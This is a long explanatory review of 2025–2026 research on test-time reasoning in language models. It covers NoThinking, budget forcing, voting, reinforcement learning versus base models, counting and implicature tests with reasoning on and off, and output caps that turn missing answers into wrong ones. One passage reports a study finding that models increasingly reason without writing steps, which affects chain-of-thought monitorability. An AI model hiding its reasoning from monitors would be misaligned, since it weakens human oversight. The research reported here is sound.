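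The researchers also tested Qwen-32B-Instruct, which has the same architecture but no special training for long reasoning. It did much worse than R1-Distill on both AIME tests, LiveCodeBench and theorem proving, even when R1-Distill skipped its trace. Much of the gain from distillation therefore remains without the trace, and it would be wrong to attribute the whole difference between R1-Distill and Qwen-Instruct to long reasoning at test time. On AMC and OlympiadBench, Qwen-Instruct also caught up at large k, so the three conditions score about the same there.

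To compare the modes at equal length, Ma and colleagues used budget forcing, a technique from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025). When the trace reaches a set number of tokens, the program inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, followed by the words "Final Answer:", so the model must answer based on its reasoning so far. The program can also extend the reasoning. If the model is about to end its reasoning early, the program suppresses the end marker and adds the word "Wait", which often leads the model to check its work again. Extending the reasoning raised the score of Muennighoff and colleagues' own model on the 2024 AIME from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 problems to 17. The gain flattened out after six extensions, and too many could send the model into loops.

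With a budget of about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, NoThinking scored 51.3% and reasoning scored 28.9%. Below roughly 3,000 tokens, NoThinking did better at every k, except on LiveCodeBench at k = 1. At about 3,500 tokens, reasoning was ahead at k = 1, but NoThinking was ahead from k = 2 onward.

Some of this comes from how Ma and colleagues matched the tokens. They first ran NoThinking, measured its average length, and then capped reasoning slightly below that. Most NoThinking replies could therefore finish, but the cap cut off many reasoning traces before the model reached an answer. A trace that would naturally run to several thousand tokens is not much use when cut off at 700. The low-budget results show that a finished short solution beats an interrupted long one, which is useful for setting a tight cap, but they are weak evidence about a model that has learned to reason briefly.

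### Choosing among parallel answers

Several short attempts can be more likely to produce a right answer than one long attempt that uses the same total number of tokens. Suppose a short attempt is right 20% of the time, and a long one uses ten times as many tokens and is right 80% of the time. Ten independent short attempts would include at least one right answer 89% of the time. They also finish sooner when run in parallel.

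This advantage holds in practice when a checker such as Lean can accept or reject each proof. On MiniF2F, several NoThinking samples solved 36.4% of the problems, against 34.8% for one fully reasoned reply. Latency, which Ma and colleagues measured as the length of the longest parallel sample, fell to about a sixth, and total tokens fell from 744,000 to 190,000. The savings were similar on ProofNet, although neither method solved more than 7% of its problems.

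Most questions come without a checker. For these, the researchers had each model's answers vote, with more weight for answers in which the model's token probabilities showed more confidence. The table gives their results in per cent, with the same cap on each sample in both modes. (Equal caps favour reasoning a little, since more of its replies run all the way to the cap.)

| Test | Cap per sample | At least one right: reasoning / NoThinking | Right after the vote: reasoning / NoThinking |
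|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3,500 | 73.3 / 77.3 | 46.7 / 50.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 3,500 | 40.0 / 53.7 | 30.0 / 33.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 2,400 | 92.5 / 95.0 | 77.5 / 85.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 3,000 | 69.4 / 71.2 | 58.5 / 55.8 |

On the 2025 AIME, a lead of nearly 14 points shrinks to 3.3, which is one problem out of 30. On OlympiadBench, reasoning takes the lead, scoring 58.5% to NoThinking's 55.8% when both get the same vote and the same cap of 3,000 tokens. One of the paper's headline results is that NoThinking beats full reasoning on this benchmark, 55.8% to 54.1%, at a ninth of the latency, but that result compares a vote over NoThinking answers with a single long reasoning reply.

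Majority voting fails when a model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one. If the model gives the right answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 30% of the time, taking more samples pushes pass@k towards 100% but also makes the vote more likely to choose the wrong answer.

### When no short attempt gets there

Sampling more answers also doesn't help if a short attempt has no real chance of solving the problem. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) built such a task in *Let Me Think!*. The model receives a shuffled list of connections that form two separate paths, along with the starting point of one path and the far ends of both. It must decide which far end is on the same path as the starting point.

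To analyse the task, they treat reasoning as a series of look-ups, each of which reveals the neighbours of one point. On paths of length 20, 19 look-ups are always enough to find the answer. With nine or fewer, no strategy does better than a coin toss, so voting among a thousand such attempts doesn't help. On a harder type of graph, with a fork at each stage, cutting the number of look-ups by around a quarter can reduce accuracy from nearly perfect to near chance. The number of votes needed to compensate then grows exponentially with the number of forks.

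The look-up model simplifies what a transformer does, and the argument for it is informal. But the researchers also tested R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the same model that Ma and colleagues used, on the forked graphs. Over part of the range, offsetting a small cut in trace length required a large increase in the number of votes. Pass@k would have hidden this, because the question has only two possible answers, and ten random guesses include the right one 99.9% of the time.

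### Longer traces against more of them

Other experiments that compare parallel samples with longer sequential reasoning, using equal numbers of tokens, seem to contradict each other. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and another open reasoning model, QwQ, *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) found that parallel samples raised the share of problems solved at least once by much more than repeated self-revision did. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that, with 16,000 tokens, parallel traces gave about 22% more accuracy than one trace prolonged with "Wait". *L1* (2025), however, reports that voting over parallel samples is almost always worse than one longer trace. Sinha and colleagues also found a clear advantage for sequential reasoning. On their running-total task, they had Gemma 3 12B vote over enough immediate answers to match the number of tokens in its chain-of-thought.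 Voting improved performance slightly but left it far below performance with chain-of-thought.

Differences in how the experiments lengthened the reasoning explain most of the conflict. The first two pushed a model to continue after it had finished. Such a model tends to return to answers it has already given, which *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes as a common failure of methods that build each new answer on earlier ones. The model in *L1* had been trained to use a requested length, and the running-total task requires the intermediate sums. Extra length seems to help much more when the problem needs the steps or the model has learned to use them than when a program merely forces the model to keep generating text.

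Muennighoff and colleagues also report that voting among as many as 64 answers from the original Qwen model never reached the score of their reasoning model. But their model had also been fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning traces, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of longer reasoning.

### Base models that catch up

Yue and colleagues ran their mathematics tests on Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, allowing up to 16,384 tokens per answer. The pass@k curves of base and trained models also crossed on programming problems and questions about images.

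Their figures for Qwen2.5-7B on a set of olympiad problems outside the training data show how it develops:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The trained model mostly solves problems that the base model could already solve. In one comparison on the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. Yue and colleagues also found, though on only two problems, that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but doesn't give it new ones. Distillation had a different effect, since a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces scored higher than its base model at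 every k. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was also trained this way, so NoThinking's success is not another case of a base model catching up.

Some of the rise at k = 1 may have little to do with reasoning. The base models received no worked examples and often produced badly formatted or nonsensical replies. A model can gain many points by learning to finish its answer in a readable form, and the base model can gain the same points by sampling more answers.

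### The dispute over new abilities

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guesses at random 1,024 times has a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once. They therefore count a correct answer only if a smaller reasoning model judges the reasoning behind it to be sound. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed ahead of its base model on both AIMEs at every k up to 1,024. The difference was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, because the base model soon solved those problems with sound reasoning too. Training did not improve results on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

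They also offer a proof that rewarding correct answers favours sound reasoning. In the proof, sound reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability α, flawed reasoning does so with a lower probability β, and p is the share of attempts that are sound. The average reward is pα + (1 − p)β. On average, sound attempts earn (1 − p)(α − β) more than this and flawed ones earn p(α − β) less, so training makes the sound ones more likely. This explains why the share of sound attempts grows, which Yue and colleagues would accept, but it applies only to reasoning that the model already produces some of the time.

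The objection about luck is strong for the AIME but weak for programming, where a guess will hardly ever pass a set of unit tests and the curves still cross. Yue and colleagues had also checked some of the reasoning by hand. For the hardest AIME problems that the base model solved, they found sound reasoning in five of six clear cases, which is reassuring but a very small sample. Wen and colleagues checked far more attempts using a fallible judge, though they ran it several times on each attempt and looked at some difficult cases themselves.

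In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) drew up to 16,384 samples per question and found that every trained model they tested lost more questions than it gained, though the net loss was slight in the larger models. One trained model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. One model with 14 billion parameters gained 8 questions and lost 23, and another gained 16 and lost 23, out of almost 3,000 each. On a few tasks, including one version of graph colouring, training still gave an advantage at the largest number of samples.

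The most persuasive reply is *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, June 2026). Training typically samples about eight attempts per problem. If one succeeds, the success rate is probably near one in eight, so pass@256 for that problem is already nearly 100%. More training on the problem cannot raise pass@256, but it does concentrate the model on a few favoured solutions and makes rare successes on other problems less likely. In the paper's run, continuing from the fifth pass through the training data to the twentieth raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. The table above shows the same pattern, with most of the gain in the first 150 steps and most of the loss afterwards. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

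Other methods from 2026 gave similar results. *CurveRL* (2026), which changes how much weight training gives to each problem, beat the base model at every k in nine of ten comparisons, while performance again declined at large k under standard training. The curriculum method also raised pass@256. These results come from small models, but they show that the decline comes from particular training recipes and is not a general limit of reinforcement learning.

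These results leave open whether the extra solutions reflect a new ability. Chen, Zheng and colleagues call a problem unsolvable for the base model if 256 samples contain no correct answer, but a problem that the model solves once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of being labelled unsolvable. Since a language model gives some probability to almost any text, experiments of this kind can't distinguish a new ability from one the base model already had but very rarely showed. They can only estimate how many samples the base model would need to produce a correct answer. In practice, the distinction often matters less than the change in reliability. Wu and colleagues found that the starting model solved hard graph-colouring problems 12% of the time and the trained model 96%, although both solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts.

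## The same weights with reasoning on and off: tests of counting and of reading

Reasoning often helps with puzzles and competition mathematics, where writing out the steps is useful. Two studies from 2026 compared models with reasoning on and off on tasks where its effect is harder to predict. One asked models to count identical letters, and the typical model gained nothing from reasoning. The other asked what a speaker means by "some" or "or", and reasoning changed many models' answers a great deal, although neither answer was simply wrong. Models sometimes kept reasoning even with it switched off, which complicated both comparisons.

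### How many letters a model can count

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) showed models a row of identical items, such as "a, a, a, a", and asked how many there were. They told the models to reply with a single integer and no explanation, and gave them no tools. Each test began with one item and tried every length once in ascending order. Only the exact number counted as correct.

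The first mistake is a poor measure of a model's limit. In 284 of 296 measurements, the model made a mistake and then gave a correct answer at some greater length. Dai and Fan therefore define counting capacity as the length beyond which the model is wrong more often than right. To find it, they try every possible cut in the record of right and wrong answers. If a cut leaves k of the n lengths below it, with c₁ correct answers below and c₂ above, the success rates on the two sides are p₁ = c₁/k and p₂ = c₂/(n − k). The capacity is the cut that maximises the log-likelihood

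ℓ(k) = c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂)

provided that p₁ is above one half and p₂ below it. Suppose a model is right at every length up to 50 except 20, and wrong from 51 to 70 except for a lucky answer at 60. A cut at 50 gives a log-likelihood of −8.9. A cut just before the slip at 20 gives −34.2 and also breaks the rule, because the model is right 61% of the time beyond it. The capacity is therefore 50. (The researchers accept a boundary only if two rates fit the record clearly better than one.)

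In tests of 205 models, every model whose limit could be established began to miscount once there were enough items. The median capacity was 50 items, and Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on had the highest, at 627.

### Gains and losses from reasoning

Dai and Fan measured the capacity of 90 hybrid models with reasoning disabled and again at medium effort. They checked the number of reasoning tokens to see whether the switch had worked, and excluded 13 pairs of results where it hadn't. In eight pairs, the provider ran the model with reasoning even when the request disabled it. A distilled version of R1, for example, wrote about 3,500 tokens per reply in both conditions. They classed the other five as not reasoning in either condition. The two results differed by at most ten items in all 13 pairs, so without this check they would have looked like evidence that reasoning makes little difference.

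In the remaining 77 pairs, the median change in capacity was zero, although the median pair used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. The middle half of the pairs ranged from a loss of three items to a gain of seven. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models, including six DeepSeek models, which had counted only 10 to 36 items without reasoning. It fell by more than a third in two models.

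The median is more reliable than the result for any one model, because two scans of the same model can differ by 20 to 30%. That variation alone may explain Claude Opus 5's drop from 179 items to 132 with reasoning on.

In 16 of the 77 pairs, the scan with reasoning on ended because the model kept reaching its 8,192-token output cap, not because it kept giving wrong numbers. For those pairs, the measured capacity with reasoning on is only a lower bound. These 16 include both of the large losses and all six of the large DeepSeek gains, so Dai and Fan repeated them with a cap of 32,768 tokens.

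| Model | Reasoning off | On, cap of 8,192 | On, cap of 32,768 | What ended the second scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (0813) | 36 | ≥ 96 | 121 | wrong answers |
| Kimi K2.6 | 76 | ≥ 56 | 93 | wrong answers |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 42 | ≥ 50 | 53 | wrong answers |
| GLM-4.6 | 41 | ≥ 53 | 45 | wrong answers |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46 | ≥ 45 | 37 | wrong answers |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 35 | ≥ 25 | 26 | wrong answers |
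| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | ≥ 70 | ≥ 80 | end of scan |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | 10 | ≥ 58 | ≥ 80 | end of scan |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 320 | ≥ 264 | ≥ 331 | token cap |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision | 139 | ≥ 76 | ≥ 106 | token cap |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52 | ≥ 72 | ≥ 85 | token cap |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 15 | ≥ 28 | ≥ 84 | token cap |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36 | ≥ 72 | ≥ 76 | token cap |
| DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus | 13 | ≥ 60 | ≥ 70 | token cap |
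| DeepSeek V4 Flash (0731) | 44 | ≥ 51 | ≥ 64 | token cap |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83 | ≥ 41 | ≥ 40 | token cap |

With the larger cap, six models reached a genuine counting limit. Four of them did better with reasoning than without it, and two did worse. Raising the cap turned Kimi K2.6's apparent loss of 20 items into a gain of 17. The new values for GLM-4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna fell below their supposed lower bounds, another sign that single scans are noisy. The other ten models still have no measured limit with reasoning on. With the new values for all 16 models, the median change across the 77 pairs rises from zero to one item, with 39 models gaining, 28 losing and 10 unchanged.

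An even larger cap might not help the eight models that ran out of tokens again. Most of them used all 32,768 tokens on rows of 40 to 100 items. Writing out an item takes three or four tokens, so the models had room to list every item many times. They mostly recounted without settling on an answer, which is a real failure even though the scan records it as running out of tokens.

### Why written steps did not help with counting

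Dai and Fan argue that a chain-of-thought helps when the model can connect what it writes to a particular place in the prompt. In a row of identical letters, writing "37 so far" does not show which letter was the 37th.

Their other tests support this. Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning on could count only 89 letters, but it could follow a chain of 299 links between named words and keep a running total through at least 320 updates. The running-total task closely resembles the one on which Sinha and colleagues found a large benefit from reasoning. The researchers also asked 13 hybrid models to track four objects through a series of swaps. With reasoning on, 12 of the 13 could follow a longer series, by a median factor of 4.6, while counting capacity rose by a factor of only 1.07.

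The copying result fits the explanation less well. Claude Sonnet 5 copied a row of as many as 448 letters exactly, five times its counting capacity. A model that can copy 448 letters and stop in the right place could in principle number them as it goes, so the letters being identical can't be the only obstacle. Perhaps the model loses its place once numbers come between the letters.

Dai and Fan classified 697 reasoning traces that ended in a wrong answer, and in 434 of them the answer did not follow from the visible working. Many models wrote out a list of their own and counted that instead. One reached 1,000 and then wrote, "Okay, that was a simulation of counting to 1000." In 55 traces, the model arrived at a number but left it out of the reply. Some providers show only a summary of the trace, so the full working may have been better than the visible part.

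### What "some" and "or" mean

If a teacher says that some students passed, most people conclude that some failed. In logic, "some" means "at least one", so the sentence would still be true if everyone had passed. People infer more because a teacher who knew that everyone had passed would normally say "all". Linguists call this kind of inference an implicature. Similarly, an offer of soup or salad usually means one of them, while the logical "or" allows both.

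*Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each model chose the everyday reading of a sentence over the literal one, with reasoning off and with reasoning on. In a typical question, a speaker says that some teenagers criticize Guy, and the model must decide whether the speaker believes that not all of them do. "Yes" is the everyday reading and "no" is the literal one.

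Reasoning made most models more literal. It lowered the share of everyday readings in Qwen3 8B by 28 percentage points for "some" and 36 for "or", and in Qwen3 32B by 51 and 47 points. Of 40 open models, 30 became significantly more literal on at least one of the two words, four became less literal, one shifted in only one answer format, and five showed no clear change. GPT-5 also became more literal, by about 20 points on each word, when its effort level went from minimal to high. But in DeepSeek V4, reasoning raised the share of everyday readings of "some" by 9 points in the Pro version and 17 in Flash.

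The results also depend on the form of the question. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed to move towards the everyday reading in yes/no questions, but it moved slightly towards the literal one when given three choices without yes/no labels. When Kou and colleagues removed the speaker's sentence, the model still said "yes" more often with reasoning on, so much of its apparent change was a greater tendency to say "yes". Qwen3 8B's yes/no results also depend partly on the wording, but it became more literal in the three-choice version too, by 34 points on "some" and 14 on "or".

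Both readings are legitimate, so these changes are not gains or losses in ability. Whether reasoning appears to help depends on the test's answer key. On one benchmark of implicatures, reasoning lowered Qwen3 8B's score for recognising the implicatures of words like "some" from 100% to 65%, but raised its score for accepting that a speaker had cancelled them from 46% to 94%. Reasoning also made Qwen3 8B 17.5 points more accurate at interpreting indirect answers, such as replying that work has been boring when asked about wanting a new challenge, so it did not make models worse at understanding people in general.

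### More tokens or a different mode

Turning reasoning on can change the prompt template (the fixed text and markers around the user's question) as well as the number of tokens. In Qwen3, the empty reasoning block is the only difference. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the effort level is part of the system prompt, and in Magistral, a model from the French company Mistral, a separate system prompt turns reasoning on. A change in the answers may therefore come partly from the change in the prompt.

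Kou and colleagues therefore ran a second kind of comparison, keeping the weights and template fixed and stopping the reasoning after a set number of tokens. The table shows the change in Qwen3 8B's everyday readings, in percentage points, compared with reasoning off.

| Reasoning allowed | "Some" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | +37.2 | +4.0 |
| 512 tokens | +5.1 | −15.2 |
| 1,024 tokens | −21.8 | −31.3 |
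| Until the model stops by itself | −28.2 | −36.4 |

A little reasoning made the model much less literal about "some", and more reasoning reversed the effect. An experimenter who compared reasoning off with a 128-token budget would report the opposite of one who let the model finish. The researchers stopped the model by inserting a phrase that mentions limited time, which might have affected the answer. When they inserted only the closing marker at 1,024 tokens, the results were almost the same (−24.4 and −34.3).

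They also cut the model's completed traces at different points and asked for an answer at each. For "some", the share of everyday readings was 36% with no trace, 52% after 128 tokens and 1% with the full trace. The model often starts from the everyday reading and later abandons it. Qwen3 32B showed the later fall but not the early rise.

Even in one model, the way reasoning is turned off can change its measured effect. When Kou and colleagues forced an empty reasoning block on Qwen3 8B instead of using the model's built-in switch, the effect of reasoning on "some" grew from −28 to −40 points, while the effect on "or" shrank by three points.

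### What remains when reasoning is off

Training for reasoning can change how a model answers even when it doesn't reason first. Kou and colleagues followed OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, through its stages of training. When answering immediately, the base model chose the everyday reading of "some" 76% of the time, compared with 40% after fine-tuning on reasoning traces. Turning reasoning on lowered this rate by 32 points at an earlier stage of training, but by only about 3 near the end. A small gap between results with reasoning on and off may therefore mean that the model's reasoning habits have carried over into its immediate answers. Not all training has this effect, since a small Qwen model trained on R1's traces chose the everyday reading far more often than its base model did.

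A model can also move its reasoning into the answer. Dai and Fan told every model to return only an integer, but 1,401 of 45,287 replies contained step-by-step counting or an explanation. In a separate test with reasoning off and a cap of 128 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted in prose until it hit the cap in 400 of 460 replies. Its measured capacity was only 39 to 65 items, depending on the answer format, compared with 320 or more under the usual cap. The figure of 320 for "reasoning off" in the table above is therefore probably due in large part to visible counting. The check that reasoning was off covered only reasoning tokens, so it missed counting in the answer. Such cases can't explain the median result, since the typical model wrote very little with reasoning off.

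Some models marketed as non-reasoning still write out long reasoning by default. *Disable “Thinking,” Still Get Thousands of Tokens* (Marie, 2026) describes an updated 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 marketed as an "Instruct" model, meant to answer directly. It scored nearly 30 points higher on AIME problems than the first Qwen3 did with reasoning off, but it wrote thousands of tokens before answering, full of doubts and partial attempts. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the model improved at answering directly. Marie tested several Instruct models under different token limits and found that they needed widely varying amounts of working, so he recommends reporting token counts alongside accuracy.

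A test labelled "reasoning off" can thus involve any of three conditions:

- **No trace.** The model skips the separate reasoning block but can write as much as it likes in the answer.
- **A short visible solution.** The model works briefly in its answer, as in the NoThinking experiments.
- **An answer with no working.** The model must give the result at once, as any test of ability without written steps requires.

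Kou and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison of immediate answers, visible working and full reasoning in the same models. The table gives the percentage of everyday readings. For the middle row, the researchers left reasoning off but asked for a chain-of-thought in the answer.

| Condition | Qwen3 8B, "some" | Qwen3 8B, "or" | Qwen3 32B, "some" | Qwen3 32B, "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 29.5 | 37.4 | 65.4 | 55.6 |
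| Working in the answer | 10.3 | 6.1 | 46.2 | 45.5 |
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | 1.0 | 15.4 | 8.1 |

Visible working alone produced most of the shift in the 8B model but less than half in the 32B model, though those middle figures are unreliable, with a standard deviation of 10 to 14 points between runs. Kou and colleagues conclude that writing a chain-of-thought is not enough to cause the full effect. The remaining difference could come from the model's training to reason in a separate trace, or from longer working.

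A model told to answer immediately may not do so, and a tight cap on output length can cause a wrong answer by cutting the working short. Kou and colleagues used a stricter method, which works when the possible answers are fixed. They wrote the beginning of the answer themselves and compared the probabilities the model gave to the two options, so the model could not write anything first. This method requires access to the model's probabilities, which providers of closed models often withhold.

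Models are also getting better at answering without written steps. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that the ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining. The gap between reasoning on and off may therefore narrow in a newer model because its immediate answers are better, even if its reasoning trace is as useful as before.

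## Output limits that turn missing answers into wrong ones

When the reasoning trace and the answer share one output cap, a long trace can reach the cap before the model starts its answer. The harness then records an error, which looks the same in the results as a wrong answer. Some game programs fill in a move instead, and researchers have mistaken such moves for strategy.

### How a short cap hides the answer

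In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) isolated the effect of the output cap by giving Qwen3 8B the same 1,319 GSM8K problems under several caps. With reasoning off, the model scored 51.6% with a cap of 256 tokens, 92.0% with 512 and 93.2% with 1,024. The share of replies that hit the cap fell from 59.2% to 3.0% and then to 0.2%. Only the cap changed, so the gain of more than 40 points came from letting the model finish more of its answers.

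With reasoning on and a cap of 256 tokens, every reply hit the cap, the average answer was zero tokens long, and the score was 8.4%. The apparent 43-point loss from reasoning at that cap comes from replies that were cut off before they reached an answer. As Verma's other book, *What Broke & Why* (2026), describes, testers commonly make this mistake by copying the cap from a setup without reasoning, where it left plenty of room.

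### The cap at which reasoning takes the lead

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, looked for the output cap at which reasoning starts to help. They ran Qwen3 8B and the newer Qwen3.5 9B and 27B on GSM8K, MATH-500 and five tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tests. These include working out dates and tracking objects through a series of swaps. The models had the same cap on total output with and without reasoning. The table gives Qwen3 8B's scores in per cent.

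| Test | Cap in tokens | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | 87.5 | 18.0 |
| GSM8K | 512 | 93.1 | 56.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 512 | 66.4 | 45.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1,024 | 75.1 | 73.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,048 | 75.1 | 86.0 |
| MATH-500 | 2,048 | 68.4 | 54.8 |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | 68.6 | 71.0 |

Reasoning begins to outscore direct answering at an output limit between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens on BIG-Bench Hard, and between 2,048 and 4,096 on MATH-500. On GSM8K it only matches direct answering, at a limit of about 2,048 tokens, and uses 744 tokens per problem compared with 153. The crossover on MATH-500 is uncertain because a 2.4-point lead is 12 problems out of 500, and the researchers found that running the same test on different hardware could change the score by five points. Results also vary by task within BIG-Bench Hard. Reasoning was already 16 points ahead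 on dates at 1,024 tokens, but still slightly behind on questions about causes at 2,048.

The researchers explain the pattern with a simple formula. If F is the share of replies that finish within the cap, a the accuracy of those replies and c the accuracy of the ones cut off, then

score = F × a + (1 − F) × c

On GSM8K with a 512-token limit, 37.4% of the reasoning replies finished, and 99.0% of those were right. Of the replies that were cut off, 31.8% were right. The score in the table is the weighted average, 0.374 × 99.0 + 0.626 × 31.8 = 56.9. The same formula gives a rough estimate of when reasoning matches the direct score of 93.1%. If finished replies stay 99% accurate and cut-off replies are all wrong, about 94% of replies must finish. At 2,048 tokens, 92.8% finished, slightly below that estimate.

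A reply without an answer can still earn credit because the scoring program falls back on the last number in the text. Without such a fallback, the score at 512 tokens drops below 6%. Much of this drop comes from the format of the answers rather than the cap, since the finished replies alone should contribute 37 points and the stricter rule must have rejected most of those too. Nie and colleagues, however, take the drop to show that cut-off traces rarely contain a readable answer.

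The researchers also argue that the penalty grows with model size, but their results show the drop between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 rather than between small and large models. With reasoning and a 512-token limit, Qwen3.5 27B scored only 18.4%, far below Qwen3 8B's 56.9%, although it did slightly better than the 8B model without reasoning. The smaller Qwen3.5 9B scored 15.5% with reasoning, while Qwen3 32B scored 60.0% in the researchers' own check on a sample of 120 problems, much like the 8B model. The newer models probably scored lower because their traces are longer. The median on GSM8K was 540 tokens for Qwen3 8B and 993 for Qwen3.5 9B, so a cap that suits one generation of models may be too small for the next.

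### Lost answers and unfinished reasoning

A short output limit can lower a model's score in two ways. The model may have worked out the answer but run out of room to give it, or its reasoning may have been cut off too early to be useful. Nie and colleagues tried to separate these two cases with further runs of Qwen3 8B on GSM8K.

| Condition | Score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, cap of 256 | 87.0 | 147 |
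| Reasoning, cap of 256 | 18.0 | 255 |
| Reasoning, cap of 512 | 56.0 | 460 |
| Reasoning, cap of 512, with 256 reserved for the answer | 56.0 | 460 |
| 256 tokens of reasoning, then a second call with reasoning off | 67.6 | 263 |

If the only problem were a lack of room for the answer, reserving 256 tokens for it should have raised the score. The score did not change, and the researchers conclude that reasoning this short is too poor to help. But the reservation may never have taken effect. The run with reserved room also had the same average length as the ordinary run and the same share of replies that hit the cap (62.6%), which would be unlikely if the program had stopped the reasoning at 256 tokens.

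The second call, which received the unfinished trace, raised the score from 18.0% to 67.6%, so at 256 tokens most of the loss came from answers that the model could have given but had no room to write. Direct answering still scored 19 points higher, and the token counts suggest this is because a direct reply contains a complete short solution. A direct reply used 147 tokens, while the second call wrote only about eight if the average of 263 covers both calls, enough to state a number but not to work anything out. Complete short solutions also beat interrupted long traces in the NoThinking experiments.

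As traces get longer, missing answers account for more of the lost accuracy. On 64 MATH-500 problems, the model was still reasoning after 4,096 tokens. Taking an answer from the unfinished text gave 37.5% accuracy, while passing that text to a second call with reasoning off gave 68.8%. In a test on all of MATH-500, the model tried a direct answer first and reasoned only if that attempt ran out of tokens. Adding the second call to this procedure raised the score from 55.0% to 67.2% with a limit of 2,048 reasoning tokens, but only from 71.8% to 74.0% with a limit of 4,096, because fewer traces were cut off. The second call did not increase the average number of tokens written.

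### A false strategic profile

A missing answer could only lower the score in the mathematics tests, but in games it can also raise it. In March 2026, Pechon-Elkins and Chun reported on 1,855 games among seven models in *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*. They later checked the raw replies and published a corrected version, retitled *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, which withdraws most of the main findings.

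The program allowed 1,024 tokens per reply, including hidden reasoning. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, often used them all on reasoning and returned an empty reply. The parser, which reads each reply, then recorded a fixed action as if the model had chosen it.

| Game | Action recorded when the reply was unusable | Kimi K2's unusable replies | Apparent result |
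|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffing game | claim 1, challenge claims of 5 or more | 99.5% | lowest rating of the seven |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | defect | 78% | highest rating of the seven |
| Sealed-bid auction | bid half of the item's value | 88.8% | perfect bidding |

Half the item's value is the optimal bid in that auction, so a model that never answered would have appeared to bid optimally.

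In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 points and the other gets none. Models that gave genuine replies cooperated in 85 to 99.5% of rounds, so an automatic defection against them usually earned 5 points. Kimi K2 reached an Elo rating of 1,886 in this game, 320 points above the next model.

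The first version of the paper also estimated how rationally each model played. It assumed that a player chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(λU), where U is the expected payoff in that round. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and a higher λ makes actions with higher expected payoffs more likely. Against an opponent that always cooperates, the payoff is 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating, so a player with λ = 1.10 defects 90% of the time. The estimate was 1.10 for Kimi K2 and about zero for every other model. Defecting always has the higher payoff within a single round, so the parser's fixed choice looked like rational play. Pechon-Elkins and Chun suggested at the time that Kimi K2's chain-of-thought might explain its result.

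In the bluffing game, the same fault made Kimi K2 look weak, because the default move, a claim of 1, almost always loses. GPT-5-mini, the other reasoning model in the bottom two, had default moves in 86% of its rounds. Elo points lost by one player go to another, so the defaults also inflated the ratings of the models that answered.

The false ratings produced a false pattern across models. The first version reported a correlation of −0.95 between ratings in the bluffing game and ratings in a game about predicting a partner's confidence, and interpreted it as a trade-off between adversarial and empathic reasoning. After the researchers removed every rating based mostly on invalid moves, only four models had valid ratings in both games, which is too few to show whether the trade-off exists.

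### The bluffing game and its target

The bluffing game lasts ten rounds. In each round, both players receive a private number from 1 to 6 and claim a number at least as high. Each player also sets a threshold and challenges the opponent's claim if it reaches that threshold. The higher claim earns 3 points, and a tie earns each player 1. A player who challenges a bluff gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4, but a player who challenges an honest claim loses 2 and the honest player gains 2. Suppose a player holding a 2 claims 5 against an honest claim of 4. The bluffer earns 3 points if the opponent doesn't challenge. If the opponent does, the bluffer ends the round with −1 and the opponent with 4.

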